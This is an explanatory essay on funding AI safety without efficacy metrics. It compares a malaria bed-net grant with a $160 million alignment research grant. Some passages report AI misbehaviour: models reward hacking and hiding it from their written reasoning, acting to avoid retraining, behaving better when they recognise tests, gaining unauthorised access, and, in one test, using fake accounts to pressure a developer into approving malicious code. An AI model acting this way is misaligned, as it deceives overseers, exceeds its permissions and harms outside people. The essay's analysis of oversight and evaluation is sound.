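# Whether AI safety can be a legitimate cause without efficacy metrics, and which other signs of importance philanthropy may accept

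## What does it mean to fund a cause without efficacy metrics?

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over AI systems. Philanthropic foundations treat it as a *cause*, a problem area that donors may fund, like global health or farm animal welfare. Some causes have an *efficacy metric*, a measure of how far the funded work achieves its aim, such as deaths averted per dollar. AI safety has no accepted efficacy metric. Its donors rely on arguments, expert judgement and forecasts, and people disagree about whether these justify giving hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

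Two grants from 2026 show the difference. The foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) paid for most of one and all of the other. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

In May 2026 GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, approved $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bed nets. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the money will buy about 92 million insecticide-treated nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029, and prevent about 67,000 deaths. That works out at roughly $4,100 per death prevented. Coefficient Giving (2026) supplied $212 million of the total.

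The other grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It works on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is base funding and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Resolution hopes to speed up progress towards alignment that deserves high confidence, or to find the obstacles that make alignment hard. Either result would count as a success, which is normal for research but makes it hard to name in advance a number that should go up or down. The announcement contains no estimate of deaths averted, or of risk reduced, per dollar.

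The net grant is typical of how GiveWell accounts for its work. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), which covers February 2025 to January 2026, reports $427 million directed to programmes that GiveWell expects to save 86,000 lives. Dividing the dollars by the lives gives just under $5,000 per life, but this overstates the cost of saving a life because the dollars include all grants, while the lives come only from grants whose primary outcome was reduced mortality. Some of the other spending looks a little like AI safety funding, since the report has 5% of the money going to research, scoping and planning, which save nobody directly.

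### From money to impact

The net grant is a good place to fix some terms, because each step between the money and the result is visible.

An *output* is what a project produces, in this case 92 million nets. An *outcome* is the change that follows, here children sleeping under the nets and fewer of them catching malaria. *Impact* is the part of that change that would not have happened without the money, and it can be much smaller. Without the new grant, the Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets in the country. With the grant, GiveWell expects the Fund to spend about the same sum on delivery alone. After allowing for this, GiveWell counts only 46 million nets as additional, half of the output.

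A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the result one cares about. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes an example. Inspecting millions of nets for holes is impractical, so GiveWell looked at how many children still slept under a net. In the months after a campaign, more than 80% of children under age one did, but the share fell to around 50% after two years and about 20% after three. The efficacy metric, $4,100 per death averted, comes last and depends on every earlier step.

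For Resolution, the same chain would run from research findings (output), to AI developers changing how they build their systems (outcome), to a lower chance of catastrophe than there would otherwise have been (impact). Findings are easy to count, but nobody has a way to measure the impact.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger lists the foundation's biggest wins, including over 100,000 lives saved through global health grants, a malaria vaccine on its way to millions of children, hundreds of thousands of homes that new housing laws will allow, and better conditions for over 3 billion farm animals. The AI safety entry is the only one without a count of beneficiaries. Berger writes that the foundation "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who went on to do important work there. This is a claim about outputs and outcomes, though it may well be true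 and may matter more than all the other wins.

### Evidence of the problem and evidence of results

*Evidence of the problem* is evidence that a danger or need is real, whether or not anyone can do anything about it. *Evidence of results* is evidence that the funded work reduces the problem. A cause can have a lot of one kind of evidence and little of the other.

Strong evidence shows that bed nets work. From a systematic review of studies in several countries, GiveWell estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. It then looked for the effect in the Congo, where provinces hold their net campaigns at different times. GiveWell compared households that lived near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. Infections and child deaths were lower on that side.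 An independent researcher has since tried to replicate the analysis, and GiveWell is still reviewing the results. GiveWell also hired a Congolese firm to interview households and community leaders, who confirmed the records of nets received, according to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*.

The size of the problem is one of the less certain parts of the case. GiveWell estimates that malaria contributes to 56% of deaths among Congolese children under five, but that figure comes from a model based on little direct data, and GiveWell thinks it could be off by 30% in either direction. The nearest check is a study of tissue samples from Sierra Leone, which found malaria in the chain of causes for 43% of 294 child deaths.

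For AI safety, the balance is reversed. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, point to AI systems that cheat on the tasks used to train them and act strategically to avoid retraining. They also cite the heads of leading AI companies, who have said that preventing catastrophe from AI should be a global priority on a par with preventing nuclear war. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions a more recent incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. All this is evidence of the problem, but its quality is uneven. The hack happened, but informed people disagree about whether much more capable systems will escape human control altogether, which is an extrapolation from such events.

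None of it shows that a given grant will help. Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge this, quoting their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who wondered in 2020 whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser did not know whether the effect would be good or bad, which is a much deeper uncertainty than GiveWell's about whether its grant will avert somewhat more or fewer than 67,000 deaths.

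Funders in this area often compare causes by *importance* (how large the problem is), *neglectedness* (how little others spend on it) and *tractability* (how far more money would help). Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) disputes only the last two. Its case against neglectedness looks weak. It cites the AI company Anthropic's valuation of around $1.5 trillion, but investors in such a company are mostly paying for it to build AI, and Resolution cites the same wealth as a reason to fund safety research outside the companies. The case against tractability is harder to answer. Jacobin argues that no robust technical plan for safe AI exists or is likely soon, and that several lines of safety research have mainly made AI systems perform better. Berger's reply, in effect, is that by early 2025 better models had made safety experiments more tractable, and that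 the field was now short of funding and talent. He is well placed to judge this, but he runs the foundation that spends the money, and he gives no measurement of how much risk it has reduced.

### Signals that are not measurements

A donor who cannot measure results needs another basis for deciding what to fund. A *non-empirical signal* is a reason other than a measurement to think a cause matters, such as an argument, an expert's judgement, a forecast or an endorsement. The term is useful, but some cases are hard to classify.

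In 2016 Coefficient Giving forecast at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by 2036. At the time this was little more than a judgement. But forecasters build up track records that anyone can score. Berger now writes that people who expected powerful AI soon have predicted recent progress much better than he did. Their next forecast will still be a judgement, but there is now some data on how accurate they have been.

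GiveWell's number also depends on judgement. The 67,000 averted deaths are a forecast about nets that nobody will hang before 2027. GiveWell gave equal weight to three conflicting estimates of child mortality and guessed what other funders would otherwise have done. The two funders' published accounts differ on this last point. GiveWell says that roughly 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have no campaign without the grant, and Coefficient Giving says 10. (One of them may have swapped the covered and uncovered provinces, since the two figures add up to 26.) GiveWell also allowed for factors outside its model, such as the charity's reputation among its partners. Its best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as the benchmark it uses to compare programmes. Its minimum for funding is 6 times, and its 25th-percentile estimate is 5.4, so by its own estimate there is more than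 a one in four chance that the grant falls below that minimum.

Unlike an AI safety estimate, the net estimate has a history of similar cases behind it. GiveWell had predicted the effects of earlier net campaigns in the same country, and judging by a national survey in 2023–24, the drop in infections was close to the prediction. It therefore seems better to treat "non-empirical" as a matter of degree. A case is more empirical when more of the steps between observation and conclusion have been measured, and when a mistake would show up sooner.

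### Three senses of "legitimate"

Whether AI safety is a legitimate cause may depend on whether "legitimate" means that funding it is permissible, that it is preferable to the alternatives, or that a donor can defend it to people with a different outlook.

Legitimacy is easiest to establish in the sense of permission. People give to opera houses and to their old universities without estimating the good done per dollar, and hardly anyone thinks they do wrong. A missing metric cannot by itself make a gift impermissible, but a serious chance of harm to other people could. Muehlhauser's doubt about whether the work helps or harms, and Jacobin's complaint that safety research speeds up AI, therefore matter more here than the absence of numbers.

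Calling the Resolution grant preferable means comparing it with other uses of the money, such as bed nets. At $4,100 per death averted, $160 million would avert about 39,000 deaths, assuming that GiveWell could find that many more nets to fund on equally good terms. A donor who thinks the grant was the better choice has to believe that it will do more good than that, at least in *expected value* (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed). That may be true, but the donor needs some reason to believe it, and being unable to measure the grant's effects doesn't provide one.

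Defending the choice to others is harder still, because the reasons have to persuade people who start from different beliefs. The case for nets can do this. Even Jacobin, a socialist magazine, says it is hard to deny that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better place for money than many of its competitors, though the magazine has little sympathy for *effective altruism* (the movement, close to both GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, that tries to work out how to do the most good). Resolution's announcement assumes that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, and it offers little to persuade readers who reject that belief.

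A donor can have good reasons for a gift without being able to justify it to others, and the reverse also happens. An experienced AI researcher may have excellent grounds for backing a project but be unable to explain them to a stranger. A donor to the local children's hospital can defend the gift to almost anyone, yet have no reason to think that it does more good than buying malaria nets would. How much a donor owes to strangers in the first place is a question for theories of philanthropic power.

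### How much money rests on such judgements

Citing a public grants database, Jacobin reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety. The foundation has also published its own figures. Manifund, a platform that raises money for AI safety projects, gives totals from the foundation's public grant lists in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

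| Source | What the 2025 figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobin | Long-term and existential risk | nearly $490m |
| Manifund | Navigating Transformative AI Fund | $324.3m |
| Manifund | Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund | $85.0m |
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $351m |
| Coefficient Giving | Biosecurity | $65m |
| Coefficient Giving | All causes | over $1bn |

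$490 million looks about right for catastrophic risks of every kind, because the two funds and biosecurity together come to $474 million, with perhaps some double counting. It is too high for AI safety alone. The foundation's own figure is $351 million, and Manifund reaches $409 million only by including all of the second fund.

The $840 million figure is more misleading because it omits at least $160 million of the year's giving. Going by Jacobin's numbers, 58% of the $840 million went to long-term risk. With the missing $160 million included, the share would be about 49% if none of that money went to long-term risk and about 65% if all of it did. Public lists sometimes miss large AI grants. For example, as of November 2026, Manifund could not find the Resolution grant in the foundation's database.

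The sums have since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to its AI safety portfolio in 2024 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It still funds measurable causes, and raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, though it calls that a one-off surge. Giving to AI safety by all the funders in Manifund's table totals about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, but some of the entries are guesses and some money is counted twice.

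Funding for AI safety may grow. Berger expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Few people decide where the AI safety money goes. At Coefficient Giving, a typical AI safety grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the foundation's AI teams.

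## What can and cannot be measured about AI safety work?

Many donors to AI safety work do not know whether it achieves anything. Future Matters, a think tank in Berlin, found that 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether work on *AI governance* (laws, standards and company policies for AI) was effective. All 22 were *earning to give*, which means taking well-paid work to donate much of the income. Six of them worked at leading AI companies, where they could presumably see some of what governance work was changing, and four of those six could not tell either. The group is small, and being unsure whether the work is effective is different from concluding that it fails, but donors to bed nets rarely have this uncertainty.

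Donors could reduce some of this ignorance by, for instance, having grantees estimate in advance how likely they are to meet their targets and later checking the results. But several obstacles to measurement would remain however much grantees reported.

### Why the effects are hard to see

A catastrophe that safety work prevents cannot be observed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. This is about as close to a visible success as the field gets, but it is still unclear what Anthropic prevented. The people involved may have had no laboratory, or too little skill to succeed even with the model's help.

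GiveWell can compare households with and without new bed nets, even though nobody can identify a particular child whom a net saved. A global catastrophe has no comparison group and no *base rate*, meaning a record of how often such events happen in comparable cases. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that an extinction is by definition unique and irreversible, which leaves funders with few or no cases to learn from. Environmental groups, by contrast, can track water quality, carbon emissions and the diversity of wildlife.

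Several years without an AI catastrophe would be little evidence that safety work had succeeded. Suppose the work halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, which would be a major success. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 95%, compared with 90% without the work. Such a decade is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the work succeeded as if it did nothing.

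Low risk can also have causes unrelated to safety work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, based on what the models can do in secret, how likely they are to be misaligned, and how well safeguards would limit the damage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

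If so, the risk would have been nearly as low without the safeguards, and a funder who helped develop them could take little credit for it. The safeguards may matter a great deal once models become more capable, but the present low risk is no evidence of that. The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In 2025 METR had also agreed that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage, again partly because its capabilities were limited.

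Credit is just as hard to divide among people. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, a California law on transparency at AI developers, and that many other stakeholders were involved. If an AI company, an advocacy group and a state senator each call their own part in a law decisive, they may all be right if the bill needed all three, but a funder who added up their claims would count the law three times. A funder could also undercount a group's influence. Future Matters notes that claiming credit in public can damage the relationships a group depends on, so some of the most influential groups may report the least.

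The impact of a research grant depends on what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff imagine a researcher, Alice, who gets a grant to study a question that ten other teams are also studying. If the others would soon have found the same answer, the grant produced the result only slightly earlier, however good Alice's paper is.

Even if a campaign could prove that it alone had delayed a powerful model by six months, people would still disagree about whether the delay had done any good. Some in the field think that making AI safe is so hard that development should pause until a solution is in sight, so they would welcome the delay. Others want to keep improving language models until the models can do much of the safety research themselves, and they might see the delay as six months lost. Measuring the delay better would not settle this disagreement, which is made worse by disagreement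 about how to value effects on the far future. People in the field have known about the problem for years. In late 2022, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went out to 229 people whom its organisers thought knowledgeable, because a lack of strategic clarity seemed to be holding the field back, and 107 replied.

Safety research may also speed up AI itself. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and it later helped to turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the field, shut down one of its core programmes over this concern. According to Campos and Schiff, Lightcone was seriously unsure whether the programme had done good or harm, because the programme had created opportunities to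 speed up AI.

The same worry applies to the $30 million that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave to OpenAI. Critics say the money contributed substantially to OpenAI's success and so accelerated AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or slightly earlier, and that the grant may have given the foundation some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Both sides know the size of the grant and what OpenAI became, but they disagree about what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

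Even measuring the speed of AI research can raise this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may well have been the responsible choice, but outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

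### Proxies that mislead

A funder who can't measure the risk may instead measure something related to it, such as how often models misbehave in tests. An accident at Google shows how badly this can go.

During training, developers reward a model for completing tasks. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns the reward without properly doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for hacking by reading it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

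A passage from Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Although the reasoning looked much better, features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

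The direction of the error matters more than the exact percentages, which may not mean much for other systems because this was a small run that contributed to no released model. Anyone who tracked only the model's words would have reported a large improvement while hacking was probably getting worse. Google could see the problem because it also examined the solutions, a check that a funder relying on a single indicator lacks.

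A safety score may also rise simply because models are becoming more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks (standard tests) with a general capability score, derived from ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability, although some did not. A company could therefore pass off general progress in capability as progress on safety. A donor who paid for research to raise a score that tracks capability might have got the same increase by waiting for the next model.

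Models have changed a lot since then, and so has the difficulty of testing them. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Successful safety work would produce this result, but so might models that behave better because they recognise that someone is testing them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report, since its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The 2024 study examined whether safety scores measured anything besides capability. Researchers now also need to ask whether a good score predicts what a model will do outside the test.

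### What funders can count

Documented incidents are fairly good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show whether safety work is effective. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

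The measured rate was nine in 43, about 21%. In that test, the model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate is a poor guide to how often such things happen in ordinary use.

Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases, found in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case turned up there in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the same four cases and no others that were as serious, which is reassuring about these transcripts. But a funder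 could not tell from the rise from three to four whether the models were getting worse, because the fourth case dated from January. If AI companies search more thoroughly in future, the number of known incidents could go up even while the models improve.

Research findings are easier to check, because a second team can repeat the work. After the AISI test, both AISI and Anthropic investigated, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Replication therefore gives good reason to believe that the behaviour was real and that it changed, but it doesn't show why, which a funder of safety training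 would need to know.

Some experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers know the right answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams to discover what it was. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective if they have enough access. However, an objective that arose by accident might be harder to find than one the researchers had planted, and nobody would be able to tell the auditors whether they had found it.

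Adoption shows that somebody used the work, which a publication count can't show. AISI, for instance, has stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests. A funder should be more careful about claiming credit for tools that AI companies adopt, because companies have commercial reasons to want models that do what customers ask and might have built a similar tool themselves. Adoption also doesn't prove that a tool works, since a company can adopt a monitor that misses most of what it should catch.

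For policy work, the best evidence of influence is probably matching text. If a sentence in a law matches one in a group's earlier proposal, and legislative staff confirm where they got it, then the group very likely influenced the law. This is stronger evidence than a count of meetings or media mentions, which are only outputs, but it doesn't show whether the law is good. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in 2026, would have introduced new rules for AI developers while overriding a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. If Congress had enacted the draft word for word, Anthropic's influence would have been clear, but people would still have disagreed about whether it was beneficial.

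Careers are easy to follow, too. Campos and Schiff describe SERI MATS, a nonprofit whose six-month programmes pair aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. A funder can find out how many graduates still work on AI safety some years later. But a selective programme picks people who are already keen and able, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help estimate the programme's own effect.

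Deciding which careers count as successes would not help. Amodei led the safety team at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic. Some people in the field think companies like Anthropic are much more careful than their competitors. Others hold them mainly responsible for accelerating AI and doubt that their safety research makes up for it. Funders would therefore disagree about whether one of the field's most influential careers was a triumph or a disaster.

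### Lives saved per dollar

Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Safety* estimates that AI safety work costs between $1.06 and $1,200 per life saved in expectation, against about $4,500 for GiveWell's top charities. It concludes that donating to AI safety could be 4 to 4,480 times as effective. (The upper figure looks like a mistake, since $4,500 divided by $1.06 is about 4,245.) It gives no source or assumptions for the range, so the numbers deserve very little weight as they stand, but we can still work out what assumptions would produce them.

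The cost per expected life saved is the amount spent divided by the product of the number of lives at stake and the reduction in the probability of losing them. The table shows how much $1 billion would have to reduce the probability of human extinction to reach each cost per expected life saved. The middle column counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, and the last column counts a trillion people, most of them not yet born.

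| Cost per expected life saved | Reduction needed, 8 billion lives | Reduction needed, 1 trillion lives |
|---|---|---|
| $1.06 | 1 in 8.5 | 1 in 1,060 |
| $1,200 | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| $4,100 (GiveWell's net grant) | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 4.1 million |

If only living people count, a price of $1.06 a life means that a billion dollars removes nearly 12 percentage points of extinction risk. At that price, the roughly $570 million in giving that Manifund counted for 2025 would have removed almost 7 points, which is very hard to believe. At $1,200 a life, it would have removed about 0.006 points.

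The estimated cost per life saved depends about as much on whose lives count as on how well the money works. Someone who thinks a billion dollars would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would estimate a cost of $125 per life saved if only living people count, and $1 if a trillion present and future people count. The estimate changes by a factor of 125 with no new information about AI or the organisations doing the work.

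By the same arithmetic, counting only people alive today, the Resolution grant would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 200,000 to match the 39,000 deaths that $160 million might avert through nets. That may be a low bar, but no available evidence could distinguish an improvement of that size from no effect, or from a slight increase in the risk.

More careful estimates are rare. Trazzi (2025) asked readers of an effective altruism forum for public cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* Michael Dickens replied that the inputs would be largely made up, that readers would disagree widely about them, and that changing them would radically change the results. The only such effort mentioned in the discussion was a set of models Nuño Sempere built in 2021. Manifund has since published an analysis of AI safety YouTubers, whose output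 is unusually easy to count.

Dickens thought people should make more of these estimates despite their problems. His own recent estimate compared conventional animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark that might lead AI developers to give their models better values concerning animals. Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the benchmark had cost roughly $30,000, about a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. Cost is the easiest input to look up, so a tenfold error there suggests that the guesses about influence on future AI systems could be off by far more. But Kaņepājs could correct the error only because Dickens had published his numbers.

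Published cost-effectiveness estimates are scarce partly because of the incentives of the people best placed to make them. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses such estimates. Austin Chen of Manifund suggested that Longview and Open Philanthropy have little reason to publish theirs, because donors will fund them either way and publication exposes them to criticism. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and earlier at GiveWell, gave a different reason, that AI changes so quickly that estimates soon go out of date. A line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party can lose much of its expected value in an election.

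In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more modest approach, in which an analyst would state a set of assumptions about AI and then estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if those assumptions were true. Such estimates could help donors who already share the assumptions choose between two AI safety organisations, but a sceptic couldn't use them to judge whether AI safety is a better use of money than bed nets.

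## Why fund work before it has results?

The case for funding AI safety before it has results starts from a general argument about giving. A long shot can do more good on average than a safe bet if the possible success is large enough, and a donor who insists on proof will miss most of the long shots. Defenders of AI safety funding add that the problem is huge, that few others pay for work on it and that more money would help. Someone could accept the general argument and still think it applies poorly to AI safety.

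### Expected value

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two imaginary $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The foundation considers them equally promising because each would prevent 500 deaths in expectation.

A donor who makes only one gift might reasonably prefer the safe grant, but the risk matters less to a foundation that makes hundreds. If it made 100 risky grants, it could expect about ten successes, and the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 38,000.

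That calculation assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for AI safety. If advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, most of the grants will have been unnecessary, and if nobody can control it, most will have failed. A large portfolio gives much less protection when so many of the grants depend on the same few facts.

The probabilities are also guesses. Coefficient Giving suspects its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants. How much to discount a rough guess matters most when the stakes are enormous, because even a tiny probability can then account for most of the expected value.

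### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, set out the foundation's approach in a 2016 essay. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for much of the total good and make up for many failures. *Hits-based giving* means choosing grants with this in mind, and he was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

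Karnofsky did not require strong evidence beforehand. Good evidence takes a sustained and expensive effort to produce, so an idea that already has it has probably attracted other funders. And some work, such as scientific research or attempts to influence policy, is hard to test in a way that predicts success, as funders of basic research know well. He also did not defer to expert opinion, although he thought it would be a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with the foundation.

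This could excuse almost any grant, so it matters what the foundation asks for instead of results. Coefficient Giving says it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs", and turns down projects when it isn't sure what success would look like. It looks for people with strong track records and considers the best and worst plausible outcomes. Its staff forecast how likely grants are to succeed and track the forecasts.

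The $160 million grant to Resolution shows how loosely a project can meet the first of these conditions. Both progress and the discovery of obstacles count as success. Resolution could still fail by producing neither, but it might take years for anyone to be sure it had.

Hits-based giving also makes it harder to guard against favouritism. Karnofsky wrote that he lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and that ignoring ideas from such people could dramatically lower the expected value of the foundation's work. He proposed safeguards, including telling the people making the decision about any relationships and seeking the views of staff without such ties. But since August 2017 the foundation has not written publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it works with, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the safeguards work.

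### What the funders of past hits knew

Coefficient Giving supports its approach with three historical successes: the Green Revolution in agriculture, the contraceptive pill and the polio vaccine. In each case, a philanthropist took a real risk but knew more beforehand than the word "bet" suggests.

The Green Revolution grew out of a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation ran in Mexico from 1943 to 1965. This was the foundation's first intensive work on agriculture, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965*, though HistPhil's *The Green Revolution* (2016), from a history blog that Open Philanthropy supported, describes three decades of earlier Rockefeller projects in the field, including plant breeding at Nanking University and training for farmers in Europe. The foundation started small in Mexico, paying $20,000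 for a survey of farming there in 1943 and $192,800 for a laboratory the next year, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Green Revolution*. Mexican wheat yields per acre later quadrupled.

The Green Revolution's effect on wheat production is clearer than how much good it did. Coefficient Giving repeats the common claim that it saved about a billion people from starvation, a figure Karnofsky's essay had quoted from Wikipedia. Harwood's *Peasant Friendly Plant Breeding and the Early Years of the Green Revolution* explains that critics often said the programmes failed to relieve world hunger, mostly because the new technology did not suit small peasant farmers.

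Katharine McCormick paid for the early research on the pill in the 1950s, when much of the medical establishment wanted nothing to do with it. But scientists already had progesterone, the hormone whose synthetic relatives went into the pill. Ali, Balachandran and O'Malley (2020), in *90 Years of progesterone*, date its isolation to about 1930. The first clinical trials took place in 1956, and an American company had an approved product by 1960, according to *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis*. (The first version contained far more hormone than modern pills and had serious side effects.)

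The polio vaccine also built on earlier science. Henry (2019) notes in *Etymologia* that three researchers had learned to grow the virus in tissue culture in the late 1940s, which made vaccine research easier. Jonas Salk then made a vaccine from killed virus, which *Vaccines Through Centuries* describes as the more traditional approach. His backers, the charity now called the March of Dimes, soon learned whether it worked. A trial with nearly two million children began in 1954, and a year later the results showed that the vaccine gave 80–90% protection, according to *Fool's-gold science*.

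These philanthropists could expect to learn within several years whether they had been right, because they could count bushels of wheat, pregnancies or cases of polio. Their examples therefore support funding work before it has results, but give much less support to funding work whose results nobody may ever be able to see.

Karnofsky's essay had a different third example, the conservative legal movement in the United States, which is closer to AI policy work. Its donors funded long-term goals with no way of predicting success and, according to the political scientist Steven Teles, profoundly changed the legal profession. Karnofsky warned that he had chosen his examples for the size of their impact, whether or not it was good, and AI policy work could likewise have a large impact that isn't good.

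### The missing failures

Successes are also much easier to remember than failures. Drawing conclusions only from the cases that did well is called *survivorship bias*, and it is a serious problem here because the argument depends on how often long shots succeed. The risky $1 million grant matches the safe one if it succeeds one time in ten, but does only half as much good if it succeeds one time in twenty. A list of famous successes can show roughly how large they get, but not how often they happen.

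Polio research had many failures that few accounts of philanthropy's great successes mention. *Pearl Kendrick, Grace Eldering, and the Pertussis Vaccine* mentions two failed sets of vaccine trials in the 1930s. In the early 1950s, researchers injected more than 55,000 healthy children in a trial of gamma globulin, a part of the blood that they hoped would prevent paralysis. *The clinical trials on gamma globulin for polio* (Mawdsley, 2017) reports that the researchers struggled to control the experiment and then suppressed the extent of the problems.

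Before he made the case for hits, Karnofsky had already raised this problem in *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (2012), his review of a casebook of 100 leading foundation projects. He complained that the casebook had no "failure stories", so nobody could use it to learn what had worked. He also found that 9 of the 14 most impressive cases dated from before 1950, although 78 of the 100 came after. He suggested that doing good had become more crowded, as governments took over work that foundations once did. If so, a modern foundation should expect fewer hits than the older cases suggest.

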